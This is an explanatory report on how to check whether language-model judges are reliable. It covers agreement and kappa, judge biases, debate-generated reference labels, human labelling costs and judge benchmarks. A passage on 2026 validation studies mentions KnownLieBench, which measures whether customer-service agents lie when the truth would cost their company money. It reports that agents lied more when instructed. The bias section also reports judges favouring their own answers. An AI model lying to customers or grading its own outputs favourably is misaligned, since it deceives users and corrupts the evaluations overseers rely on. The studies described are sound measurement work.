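# Using multi-agent debate to check which language models are reliable judges

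## What it means to check a judge

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce free text, which is hard to score. Two good summaries of one article may share few phrases, so older automatic metrics, which count the words an output shares with a reference text, often correlate poorly with human opinion on open-ended tasks. Human readers do better, but they are slow and expensive. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on 620 questions from practising physicians, which produced 4,960 answers to read. Developers and researchers therefore use language models for much of the grading. A language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models is called a *judge*. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) describes judges that score one output at a time, judges that work through a checklist, and judges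 that choose between two outputs.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) recounts that the approach became popular with MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions on which GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes, from earlier work, that agreement with people varies with the task and with the expertise of the human raters. Agreement can also vary within a task. *Can Large Language Models be Trusted for Evaluation?* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2024) reports that on coding items, GPT-4 Turbo matched the reference verdicts 82.5% of the time for interpretability but only 60% for helpfulness. Auto-J, an open model trained for grading, ranged from 80% on the creativity of dialogue to 35% on the helpfulness of mathematics answers. These models date from 2023, and the reference verdicts came from a discussion between models,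 so the percentages are weak evidence about today's judges. Still, because results can vary this much, a good result on one task does not justify using the same judge on another.

A *criterion* is the standard the judge must apply, such as helpfulness or factual accuracy. In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge receives the criterion, a user's prompt and two responses, and returns a verdict on which response is better. Most set-ups allow a tie. A *reference label* is the verdict that counts as correct for an item, whether it comes from people, an answer key or some other procedure. *Meta-evaluation* means measuring how good a judge is, usually by comparing its verdicts with reference labels. The judge being tested is the *candidate judge*.

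### Agreement and chance

The simplest measure is the *agreement rate*, the share of items on which the candidate judge and the reference label coincide. With $j_i$ for the judge's verdict on item $i$, $r_i$ for the reference label and $n$ items in all:

$$\text{agreement rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\,j_i = r_i\,]$$

The bracket counts 1 when the two verdicts are the same and 0 otherwise. The trouble with this measure is that two sources of verdicts will often coincide by luck, and they will do so more often when one verdict is much more common than the others. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

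$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_k^{J}\,p_k^{R}$$

Here $p_o$ is the agreement rate and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. For each possible verdict $k$, we multiply the share of items on which the judge gives $k$ by the share on which the reference gives it, and $p_e$ is the sum of these products. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

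Suppose that a strong system A meets a weak system B on 100 prompts, and that the reference labels favour A on 90 of them. A candidate judge produces these counts:

| | Reference: A better | Reference: B better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: A better | 85 | 8 | 93 |
| Judge: B better | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The agreement rate is 87%, but chance alone would give 0.93 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.10 = 0.844, so kappa is (0.87 − 0.844) / (1 − 0.844), or about 0.17. The judge found only two of the ten cases in which B was better. A program that always answered "A" would have a higher agreement rate, 90%, but a kappa of 0.

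A percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often each verdict was given. The best configuration in Soumik's comparison of five judges reached 71.0% agreement with human labels and a kappa of 0.549. Its kappa is far higher than that of the judge in the table, although its percentage agreement is lower. The two figures imply that chance would have produced only about 36% agreement.

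A judge's kappa should be compared with the kappa between people, because people do not fully agree with each other either. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reported an average kappa of 0.801 between human annotators, on 1,994 items with three annotations each. Of the 54 judges it screened, 36 had scores that correlated strongly with the human scores (0.80 or more), but only 27 reached the top tier, which also depended on Cohen's kappa. The two measures can differ because correlation ignores a constant offset. If a judge scores every answer one point too high, its scores correlate perfectly with the human scores but never match them.

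### Single verdicts and overall winners

Many people use judges to find out which of two systems is better, or to rank several, and do not care about any single verdict. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) lists, among the usual ways to validate a judge, both agreement with human preferences or labels on individual items and correlation between rankings of systems. Chern and colleagues define a deliberately coarse measure of system-level agreement, which equals 1 if the judge's most frequent verdict over the whole set matches the most frequent reference verdict, and 0 otherwise.

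A judge can be poor on items and still right about the winner. Say that people compare systems X and Y on 100 prompts and prefer X on 70. The candidate judge reverses the human verdict on 40% of the items, whichever system won. It takes 28 wins away from X and gives X 12 that belonged to Y, so X finishes ahead by 54 to 46. Agreement on items is 60% and kappa is 0.17, yet the judge names the correct winner. More generally, if X deserves a share $w$ of the wins and errors strike both systems at the same rate $e$, the judge will on average record a share of

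$$0.5 + (w - 0.5)(1 - 2e)$$

for X. The lead shrinks but stays on the right side as long as $e$ is below one half. What the errors cost is sample size. A result of 54 to 46 on 100 items could easily be luck, and telling such a lead from a draw takes roughly thirty times as many comparisons as telling 70 to 30 from a draw.

All of this assumes that the judge is equally likely to make an error on X's wins and Y's wins. If the judge instead dislikes something about X's style, it might reverse 28 of X's 70 wins and get all of Y's wins right. Agreement on items would rise to 72% and kappa to 0.47, but Y would now win by 58 to 42. This judge would score better on both item-level measures while picking the wrong winner.

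Real judges show both patterns. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges decide 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had a kappa of only 0.27 with the human votes, but its ranking of the nine systems was close to the human ranking, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89. Kendall's tau is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. With nine systems, 0.89 means that 2 of the 36 pairs are reversed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off, had a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of 0.17, or 15 reversed pairs. The median tau was 0.67, below the 0.8 that Han and Kim had set in advance as the threshold for a stable ranking. The kappa values are probably low partly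 because each reference label was a single vote by a single user. The misplaced systems are harder to attribute to noise. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, acting as judges, ranked the older Claude Opus 4 fourth of nine, while the voters ranked it seventh.

A judge can also have a high rank correlation and still make errors at the top of the ranking, where accuracy matters most. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), which covers judges in information retrieval, cites earlier work in which model verdicts ranked systems well overall but didn't reliably identify the best ones.

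### Known biases

Errors that lean one way are biases, and several of them turn up again and again in judges.

- Position bias makes the verdict depend on which response comes first: when Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, swapped the order for four small open models, the preferred response changed on 32% to 50% of pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult comparisons, and on 17% to 38% of pairs from MT-Bench.
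- Length bias favours the longer response whatever it contains: on pairs where one answer merely expanded the other, Soumik found that Llama 3.3 leaned towards the longer version by 44 percentage points.
- Self-preference favours the judge's own output: all eight judges tested by Ansari and colleagues ranked their own answers higher than the other judges ranked those same answers, by 1.22 places out of eight on average.
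- Style bias favours a format: four of the five judges in Soumik's study strongly preferred text with markdown headings and lists to plain prose with the same content.

These biases vary between judges and datasets, so no fixed correction can remove them. On the same pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 leaned 12 points towards the shorter answer and Llama 3.3 leaned towards the longer one. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). On a set of summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the second response in 273 of the 329 cases where order mattered. Soumik calls position bias negligible in current models, at 0.04 or less. That test showed judges two identical responses and measured the net lean towards the first. It would miss a judge whose verdicts on close but different responses change with the order, sometimes in favour of the first and sometimes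 the second. Shaik and colleagues counted these changes.

A model may rank its own answer first because the answer is good, which also makes self-preference hard to measure. Ansari and colleagues therefore hold the answer fixed and change only the judge. They still measure each judge against other models, because the physicians' review was not complete. Arena (2026), the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, compared judges with people instead and reports that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. Hiding which model wrote each answer does not help much, since Ansari and colleagues had hidden it and found that revealing it slightly reduced the effect.

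### Where the reference labels come from

If biases depend on the judge and the task, a judge has to be checked on the task at hand. The check can compare its verdicts with reference labels for that task. Human labels are the most trusted and the most expensive, particularly when the items call for specialists. A benchmark provides labels already collected or derived from an answer key, which makes the check cheap to repeat but limits it to the tasks and criteria that the benchmark covers. Models can also label new items by debating them, leaving only the unresolved ones to a person, as in ScaleEval, the system of Chern and colleagues. Without labels, one can look for contradictions in the judge's own verdicts, for instance by swapping the order of the responses, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) does. However, consistency is weaker evidence than agreement with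 reference labels. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* mentions two small judges whose results were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel.

*Multi-agent debate* is a procedure in which several model instances, the *debaters*, discuss an item before settling on a verdict. Each debater first receives the criterion, the prompt and the two responses, and gives a verdict with reasons without seeing what the others wrote. In the next round, each debater reads the others' verdicts and reasons, then keeps or changes its own verdict. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until they reach *consensus*, meaning that all give the same verdict. If they don't reach consensus, some systems take a majority vote and others pass the item to a person.

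Debate can be used to grade responses, or to produce reference labels for testing a separate candidate judge. This report is about the second use. Yu reviews several systems of the first kind, including ChatEval and CourtEval. In ChatEval, debaters with different assigned roles discuss a response and arrive at a rating. In CourtEval, one model grades the response, a second attacks the grade, a third defends the response, and the first then revises its score. When debate is used to test a judge, the debaters label the items themselves without seeing the candidate judge's work. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) describes a different approach, in which a model called a meta-judge reads another judge's evaluation and assesses it directly.

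A mistake does more harm in a reference label than in a grade. When a debate acts as the judge, a wrong verdict spoils the grade of one response, but when the debate supplies the reference label, a wrong verdict counts against every candidate judge that got the item right and in favour of every one that made the same mistake. If the debaters all agree on the wrong verdict, a *false consensus*, a design that escalates only disagreements never sends the item to a person. How often this happens has to be measured, but unanimity among models does not guarantee a correct verdict. Han and Kim cite an analysis by Arena in which twelve judges, voting without discussion, all chose the same response and the human voter agreed with them only 60.6% of the time. Some of that disagreement must be noise in individual votes, though we can't tell how much from the figure alone.

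## Checking a judge by hand

The most direct check is to have people label some of the items the candidate judge has graded and compare their labels with its verdicts. The results depend heavily on which items people see and how their disagreements are resolved.

### The MT-Bench study

The 80% agreement figure that made judges popular comes from a check of this kind. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and collected answers from six models, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as a chat assistant. Each of the 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of anonymous answers to at least 20 questions and voted separately on the first answer and the follow-up. They cast about 3,000 votes in total. GPT-4 judged every pair twice, once with the answers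 in each order, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie.

| Votes compared | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, all votes | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| First answer, ties removed | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Follow-up, all votes | 66% | 67% | 33% |
| Follow-up, ties removed | 85% | 82% | 50% |

GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time only when ties are excluded. For the first answers, excluding ties removed more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and a person, leaving 859 of 1,343. The removed comparisons included every case in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. The 66% agreement rate, which includes ties, is more relevant to a developer who needs a verdict on every item.

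It is also tempting to read 85% against 81% as a sign that GPT-4 represents people better than they represent each other. That doesn't follow. Suppose that a share $q_{ik}$ of people would give verdict $k$ on item $i$. The probability that two randomly chosen people agree on the item, and the highest probability with which any fixed verdict can match a randomly chosen person, are

$$\sum_k q_{ik}^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_k q_{ik}$$

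A judge that always sides with the majority agrees with people at least as often as two people agree with each other. If 70% of people prefer A and 30% prefer B, two people agree 58% of the time, while a judge that answers "A" agrees with 70% of them. Zheng and colleagues note this problem and compare individual labellers with the majority verdict to get an upper limit on agreement. For the first answers, the limit is 90% with ties removed and 81% with all votes, and GPT-4 scores below both.

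Agreement also depended on how far apart the models were in quality. With ties removed, it rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. An average over six very unequal models is therefore a poor guide to agreement on two versions of the same model, whose answers will usually be close in quality.

The second half of the study used 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, cast from 2,114 different internet addresses. GPT-4 agreed with these voters 64% of the time, or 87% with ties removed. Each conversation had only one voter, so the study could not measure how often people agreed with each other on these votes.

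### Validation in 2026

More recent papers often use a judge to measure something else and validate the judge on a small sample. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, which tests whether customer-service agents lie when the truth would cost their company money. A judge reads each dialogue and decides whether the agent lied. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that encounter contradictory evidence. Its judge decides whether the agent noticed the contradiction and whether the final answer admits uncertainty. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to decide whether agents completed tasks involving images and software tools. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) uses one to classify how models respond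 when a user disputes their answer.

| Study | Items labelled by people | Agreement between people | Agreement of judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnownLieBench | 60, by two annotators | disagreements settled by adjudication | 92.8%, kappa 0.82 |
| Sun and colleagues, noticing a contradiction | 50, by three annotators | 76.0%, kappa 0.49 | 70.0%, kappa 0.41 |
| Sun and colleagues, admitting uncertainty | 50, by three annotators | 85.3%, kappa 0.63 | 72.0%, kappa 0.43 |
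| Ma and colleagues | 100, by three annotators | kappa 0.78 | 86%, kappa 0.71 |
| Alnasser and colleagues | 320 by one expert, 100 of them by a second | 77.5%, kappa 0.58 | 82.2%, kappa 0.67 |

The reference labels in the last column were produced in different ways: by adjudicated consensus in KnownLieBench, by a majority of three for Sun and Ma, and from a single expert's opinion for Alnasser. A majority is less noisy than one person, so a judge of the same quality will usually score higher against it. This makes the results of Sun and colleagues look worse, because their judge agreed with the majority less often than the annotators agreed with each other.

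Some of these studies take good precautions. Sun's annotators saw only the text the judge saw, and did not know the judge's verdict or which agent had produced the text. For KnownLieBench, the annotators labelled 30 of the 60 items only after the researchers had finalized the judge's instructions, so nobody could tune the instructions to those labels.

### What small samples can show

A sample of 50 or 100 items will expose a judge that is badly wrong, but it is much less useful for choosing between judges that are all fairly good. KnownLieBench accepted a judge only if its kappa was at least 0.70 on both sets of 30 items and people rejected at most 15% of its accusations of lying. Two of the five candidates passed, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash failed because its kappa was 0.638 on the first set, although it was 1.000 on the second. Over all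 60 items, Gemini agreed with the human labels 91.7% of the time and GPT-5.1 92.8% of the time, a difference of less than one item.

Gemini's figures imply that it made five errors, all in the first set. With four, its kappa there would have been about 0.71 and it would have passed, so the outcome depended on a few items despite the strict threshold. Every candidate scored higher on the second set, which suggests that it was easier.

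Two judges that passed could still give different measurements. When the researchers re-graded stored dialogues from three agents, the lying rates measured by Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 differed by 6.8 percentage points on average and by 16 points in the worst case. Part of the gap came from Claude's malformed outputs, which the software counted as "no lie". Gemini, the rejected candidate, differed from GPT-5.1 by only 3.4 points on average. All five candidates still found that agents lied more often when explicitly instructed to than when merely given an incentive. The choice of candidate mattered little for detecting a large difference like this one, but it mattered a good deal for measuring the exact rates.

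Samples of this size also leave few items in each group when they are divided. The 60 items in KnownLieBench cover eight kinds of business, or seven to eight items each. The 320 responses labelled for Alnasser and colleagues come from 14 models, or about 23 per model. A judge that is unfair to one system, and so names the wrong winner, could therefore pass such a check.

What 100 items can reveal is a strong lean in the errors. In the sample of Ma and colleagues, the human majority passed 44 attempts and failed 56. The judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, wrongly passed 2 of the 56 failures, and its overall pass rate of 34% implies that it wrongly failed 12 of the 44 successes. Ma and colleagues conclude that their published success rates are lower bounds. The size of the effect is worth working out. If an agent truly succeeds on a share $s$ of tasks and these error rates hold, the judge will pass a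 share of

$$\frac{32}{44}\,s + \frac{2}{56}\,(1-s)$$

The best agent in the study, Claude 4.5 Opus, had a judged success rate of 48.8%. Solving for $s$ gives about 65%. The paper's headline result is that even the best model succeeds less than half the time, and this may therefore be partly a product of the judge's strictness. The correction is rough, because it rests on 44 successes and assumes that the judge is equally strict with every agent. (The 15% limit in KnownLieBench refers to a different quantity, the share of the judge's positive verdicts that people rejected. By that definition Ma's judge has a rate of 2 in 34.)

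Rare verdicts are hard to check with a small random sample. In the full data of Sun and colleagues, only 11% to 14% of labels are positive, so 50 items drawn at random would contain about six or seven positives. The agreement and kappa in their human sample imply that chance agreement was near 50%, which suggests a much more even mix of positives and negatives than in the full data. This makes the sample more informative about the rare cases, but its agreement rate can't be applied directly to the full data.

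The same study shows why agreement between models is a weak substitute for human labels. Three judges from different companies agreed with each other on 86% to 93% of all items, far above the GPT-5 judge's 70% and 72% agreement with people. Much of the agreement between judges is due to chance, since most verdicts are "no". Kappas between the judges ranged from 0.41 to 0.64, compared with 0.41 and 0.43 for GPT-5 against the human majority. Sun and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which corrects less for chance when one label dominates, because rare labels can depress kappa even when raters agree. By that measure, the judges agree at 0.82 to 0.92. The choice of measure matters most where the researchers supplied the contradiction with the question. There, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 agreed on 96.1% of verdicts about whether the contradiction was noticed, with an AC1 of 0.96 and a kappa of 0.17.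 The AC1 fairly summarizes how often their verdicts match, but the study is about the rare cases, and the two judges often differed on those.

### The cost in hours

Better samples need more labels, and careful labeling takes time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports how long 20 graduate-level annotators took on 50 questions from SAGE, its test suite for judges. Each question comes with six answers, which make 15 pairs. In the easy version, six models of clearly different ability wrote the answers, and a comparison took 7.3 minutes on average. In the hard version, one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote all six, and the average was 10.4 minutes.

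At that speed, three annotators who each label 300 hard comparisons need

$$300 \times 3 \times 10.4 \text{ minutes} = 9{,}360 \text{ minutes} = 156 \text{ hours}$$

or about four weeks of full-time work for one person. The same number of easy comparisons would take 110 hours. Zheng and colleagues paid their labellers $20 for 20 questions, which they put at about $35 an hour. At that hourly rate, 156 hours cost roughly $5,500.

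Zheng's labellers worked much faster. Their pay implies about 1.7 minutes per question, including the follow-up, and at that speed 900 labels would take 26 hours. SAGE's longer answers may explain part of the difference, since its hard comparisons average 1,911 tokens (word fragments). The payment scheme may explain another part, since people paid by the question earn more by hurrying. Neither figure is a safe basis for budgeting a labelling project without timing a few items first.

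Most teams cannot check a judge by hand at the scale of an automatic test. One full run of SAGE needs 19,500 verdicts, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* estimates that people would need 100 24-hour days and $81,981 to produce them. Its assumed reading speed works out to 7.35 minutes per verdict. At the measured 10.4 minutes, the job would take 3,380 hours, or over a year and a half of full-time work for one person.

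One set of reference labels can test many candidate judges, so adding a judge requires no more labeling. All five candidates for KnownLieBench judged the same 60 items. Each new task or criterion, however, needs its own labels. Developers who keep adjusting a judge against the same labels also need new ones to find out whether it has really improved.

### When people disagree

The SAGE study also measured how often people's verdicts conflict when they see the same pair of answers in both orders. The verdicts conflicted for 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard pairs. These figures include pairs judged a tie in one order but not in the other.

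These figures combine disagreement between people with any effect of the order, because the two orders went to different annotators. They can't be compared directly with the models' figures, which measure how often a model conflicts with itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent model on SAGE, did so on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard pairs, and these rates look better than the human result. A fairer comparison would show the same person both orders, some weeks apart.

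*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* treats the conflicts as noise and argues that human labels are an unreliable standard. Some disagreement is surely error, since people get tired and miss mistakes in long answers. But some items are *indeterminate*, meaning that the instructions allow more than one reasonable verdict. For example, readers asked "which is more helpful?" can reasonably disagree about whether a short answer or a thorough one is better. The rise in conflicts from easy to hard pairs fits both explanations, because when two answers are nearly equal, a small mistake or a small difference in taste can reverse the verdict.

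When a labeller's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the labeller GPT-4's explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. Labellers called it reasonable in 75% of cases but wanted to change their own vote in only 34%. That leaves 41% in which they accepted the opposite verdict as reasonable but kept their own, as one would expect if the item was indeterminate. In the 34%, some labellers may have recognised a real mistake, and others may have given way to a confident argument. We can't tell these cases apart because the labellers read only GPT-4's reasons.

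Vague categories also cause disagreement, but researchers can fix them. The two experts working with Alnasser and colleagues judged whether a model had maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim. Much of their disagreement was about how much change counts as a modification, and their kappa was 0.54. It rose to 0.67 when the researchers merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced".

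How to handle a disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. If a written rule determines the correct label, as in KnownLieBench, annotators can check the rule and correct the label. If the criterion leaves room for taste, a majority vote produces a single label but hides the split. With three annotators and two possible verdicts, the 76% agreement that Sun and colleagues report means that all three agreed on 32 of the 50 items. On the other 18, the reference label came from a two-to-one vote, and replacing one annotator could have reversed it. A judge that sides with the minority on such an item may not have made a mistake.

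Scoring a judge separately on the items where people agree can reveal errors that human disagreement does not easily explain. On the four-way question about the claim, Alnasser and colleagues' judge had a kappa of 0.52 with the first expert, almost the same as the 0.54 between the two experts. They take this as a sign that the difficulty lies mostly in the fine distinctions and not in the judge. But the experts agreed on 69 of the 100 items that both had labelled, and when Alnasser and colleagues scored the judge on those 69, it matched the shared verdict on only 31 (44.9%). With the merged categories, it matched the shared verdict 85.2% of the time, so it could tell whether a model had kept or dropped its claim but not how far the claim had changed.

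## Checking a judge with a benchmark

A benchmark for judges is a fixed set of items with reference labels that anyone can reuse. Some benchmarks also choose items with an objectively correct verdict, so that a judge's errors can't be explained as reasonable differences of opinion.

### How JudgeBench makes its labels

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, argue that crowd workers are unreliable on hard technical questions, because they may prefer whichever answer is longer or sounds more plausible. They therefore take their labels from answer keys:

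1. Take a question that has a known answer and a program that can check it.
2. Ask one strong model, GPT-4o, for several responses.
3. Run the checking program on each response.
4. Have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, assess each solution regardless of its format, and discard responses on which it disagrees with the program.
5. Drop the question if all the remaining responses are right or all are wrong. Otherwise, pair a right response with a wrong one.

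The correct response is the reference label, so nobody has to state a preference. Step 4 is included because the program sometimes rejected a correct solution over a formatting error. A judge could have spotted such a "wrong" response from its format alone.

Tan and colleagues use a single model in step 2 because responses from different models differ in style and quality, which a judge could use as a shortcut. A model that solves a question only some of the time also tends to make mistakes that are hard to spot. The procedure produced 350 pairs from GPT-4o and, in a second run, 270 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

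| Subject | Source of the questions | GPT-4o pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro, college exam questions | 154 | 154 |
| Reasoning | LiveBench, including logic puzzles | 98 | 51 |
| Mathematics | LiveBench, competition problems | 56 | 34 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench, programming contests | 42 | 31 |

Using one model to write all the response pairs makes the benchmark unfair to that model as a candidate judge, because the pairs are especially hard for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly on 64.3% of GPT-4o's pairs but only 44.8% of its own. GPT-4o had the best score on Claude's pairs, at 53.9%.

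The labels for multiple-choice questions also reflect only the final option, so a response that reaches the right option through bad reasoning still counts as correct. A judge that marks it down for the reasoning is scored as wrong.

### JudgeBench scores in 2024 and 2026

Each judge sees every pair twice, once in each order. It gets credit if it picks the right response both times, or once with a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts count as wrong, so a judge that always picks the first response scores 0%, and one that flips a coin each time scores about 25%. Tan and colleagues compare their results with a random baseline of 50%, but a guessing judge would reach that only if it picked the same response in both orders. Several judges scored in the thirties, probably because they were inconsistent rather than worse than guessing.

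At launch, GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% when prompted to write its own answer first. o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, reached 75.4%. A later revision of the paper added o3-mini, which scored 80.9% at its highest reasoning setting.

The best scores are now much higher. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the JudgeBench labels 96.4% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed 95.6% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with the launch scores, because each judge gave only one verdict per pair and so could not lose points for contradicting itself. GPT-4o, which appears in both studies, scored 66.7% under the newer rule, about ten points above its best launch result. The best judges of 2026 still scored almost 30 points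 higher than GPT-4o under that rule, with built-in reasoning switched off for several models, including Gemini.

The top two judges differ by about three items out of 350. Their order reverses under kappa, which is 0.875 for Claude and 0.841 for Gemini. If right answers were split evenly between the two positions and the judges never returned a tie, 96.4% agreement would give a kappa of 0.93. Both reported kappas are lower, so the percentages and the kappas probably treat ties differently.

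JudgeBench measures something close to the ability to solve its problems. When Tan and colleagues asked models to answer the questions directly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6%, almost the same as its score as a judge. GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. The two scores match less closely within subjects. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 64.3% of the coding problems but chose the right program in only 26.2% of the coding pairs, while in mathematics it judged better than it solved. A high score is good evidence that a model can check technical answers, but weaker evidence that it can assess tone or helpfulness.

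### LLMBar and RewardBench 2

LLMBar tests whether a judge can identify which of two responses follows an instruction. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) describe its 419 pairs of responses in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. They checked every pair and changed or removed those without a clearly better response. Expert annotators agreed on 94% of the labels, whereas Zheng and colleagues found 63% agreement between people on the first answers in MT-Bench.

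One hundred of the pairs come from existing collections of human preferences. The other 319 are adversarial, meaning that the worse response is designed to look better. To make most of these, Zeng and colleagues took an instruction, found or generated a similar but different one, and had a strong model answer the second. They paired this polished but misdirected response with a plainer response to the original instruction. They then collected eight verdicts on each pair from judges based on ChatGPT, and discarded the pair if most were correct.

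That filter makes the adversarial part unusually hard for ChatGPT and similar models. GPT-3.5 Turbo later scored 82.5% on the ordinary pairs and 36.4% on the adversarial ones, but the second figure doesn't measure its accuracy on everyday work. GPT-4 scored 93.5% and 73.1% with a plain prompt. Adding a few rules, such as giving priority to whether an answer follows the instruction, raised its adversarial score to 80.8%, and the best combination of prompts reached 82.8%.

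Small judges still often get these pairs wrong. *VERA* (2026), which proposes a way to adapt judges periodically, reports 65.0% for a judge with 8 billion parameters and 70.2% for one with 14 billion. Both beat their baselines, but neither reaches the score GPT-4 got with a plain prompt in 2023. Researchers also use LLMBar to check other methods. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that SAGE's measures correlate strongly with error rates on LLMBar's adversarial part.

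RewardBench 2 covers more ground. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, designed it mainly for reward models, which give a response a numerical score and supply the feedback signal when developers train other models. It works for judges too. Apart from the Ties items, each of its 1,865 prompts comes with one right response and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The labels come from several sources:

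| Domain | Prompts | How the researchers decide what is right |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | two models assess accuracy separately and must agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | a program checks a constraint, such as avoiding a letter |
| Mathematics | 183 | a majority vote selects candidates, then people check each item |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applies written rules, then people check each item |
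| Focus | 495 | the wrong responses answer an altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | people write and check questions with several right answers |

The labels for the factuality items, about a quarter of the benchmark, therefore depend on consensus between two models. Malik and colleagues checked only a sample of these labels by hand. They carry the same risk of false consensus as labels from a debate.

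The best judges in that study, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, scored only 79.5% and 76.5% overall. On precise instructions they scored 61.9% and 41.9%. Both models date from the first half of 2025, so newer ones may do much better.

Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench, which used pairs. The change of format could explain much of this. If a judge beats each wrong response with probability $p$, and the three comparisons are independent, it picks the right response out of four with probability

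$$p^3, \qquad \text{for example} \qquad 0.9^3 \approx 0.73$$

A judge that is right on 90% of pairs would drop to 73% if it had to get three independent comparisons right, even if the items were no harder. Real comparisons are not independent, since a judge that misunderstands a question may get all three wrong, so the format would lower its score by less.

### Changing the prompt or the dataset

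A benchmark score applies to a model only as it was used in the test. In *ReIFE*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2024) measured how much the method of judging matters. They ran 25 open models as judges under 15 protocols, or methods of reaching a verdict, on 1,030 pairs with human labels. The pairs came from both parts of LLMBar, from MT-Bench, and from InstruSum, a set of summaries written to specific requirements.

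The ranking of models hardly depended on the protocol. Liu and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.983 (1 means the same order) between the ranking under the simplest prompt and the ranking by average accuracy over all 15 protocols. A correlation this high is easier to get when the models differ greatly in accuracy, and these ranged from near chance to about 84%. The order did change among models with similar accuracy. Llama 3 70B was third with the simplest prompt and fifth on average, although less than a point separated it from its two rivals in both rankings. Choosing between two strong judges therefore takes more than one protocol, although one is enough to tell a strong judge from a weak one.

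The ranking of protocols was less stable. The protocol that examines each response separately before comparing them had the best average over all models, but it came seventh when Liu and colleagues paired every protocol with the model that suited it best. Elaborate methods often did worse than the simple prompt, which averaged 66.2%. A two-round debate in which one model played several roles averaged 62.3%, and its verdicts contradicted each other more often than any other protocol's when the order of the responses changed.

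The choice of dataset affected model rankings more than the protocol did. Rankings on the adversarial part of LLMBar had the weakest correlation with the rest. For example, Llama 2 70B scored 80.0% on the ordinary LLMBar pairs but 32.4% on the adversarial ones, while Llama 2 7B scored 42.5% and 49.5%. The smaller model was close to guessing on both. The larger one had learned to recognize good writing, which led it to prefer polished responses to the wrong instruction on the adversarial pairs.

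### Leaks and saturation

A public benchmark can leak into training data. Tan and colleagues suspect this happened to the reasoning items in the first RewardBench, where the best model scored 97%, because many developers train reward models on one of the source datasets. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts from unreleased user conversations and checked for overlap with twenty common benchmarks. Now that RewardBench 2 is public, its prompts can leak into training data too.

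A model might have seen JudgeBench's pairs during training, or it might have seen the original question with its answer, in which case it can choose correctly without assessing either response. We can't tell from a score of 96% whether the judge worked out its choices or remembered them. Repeating the procedure on new questions addresses this problem. LiveBench releases new questions every month for this reason, so fresh pairs need computing time but no new labelling. A much lower score on the fresh pairs would suggest a leak, as long as the new questions are about as hard as the old ones.

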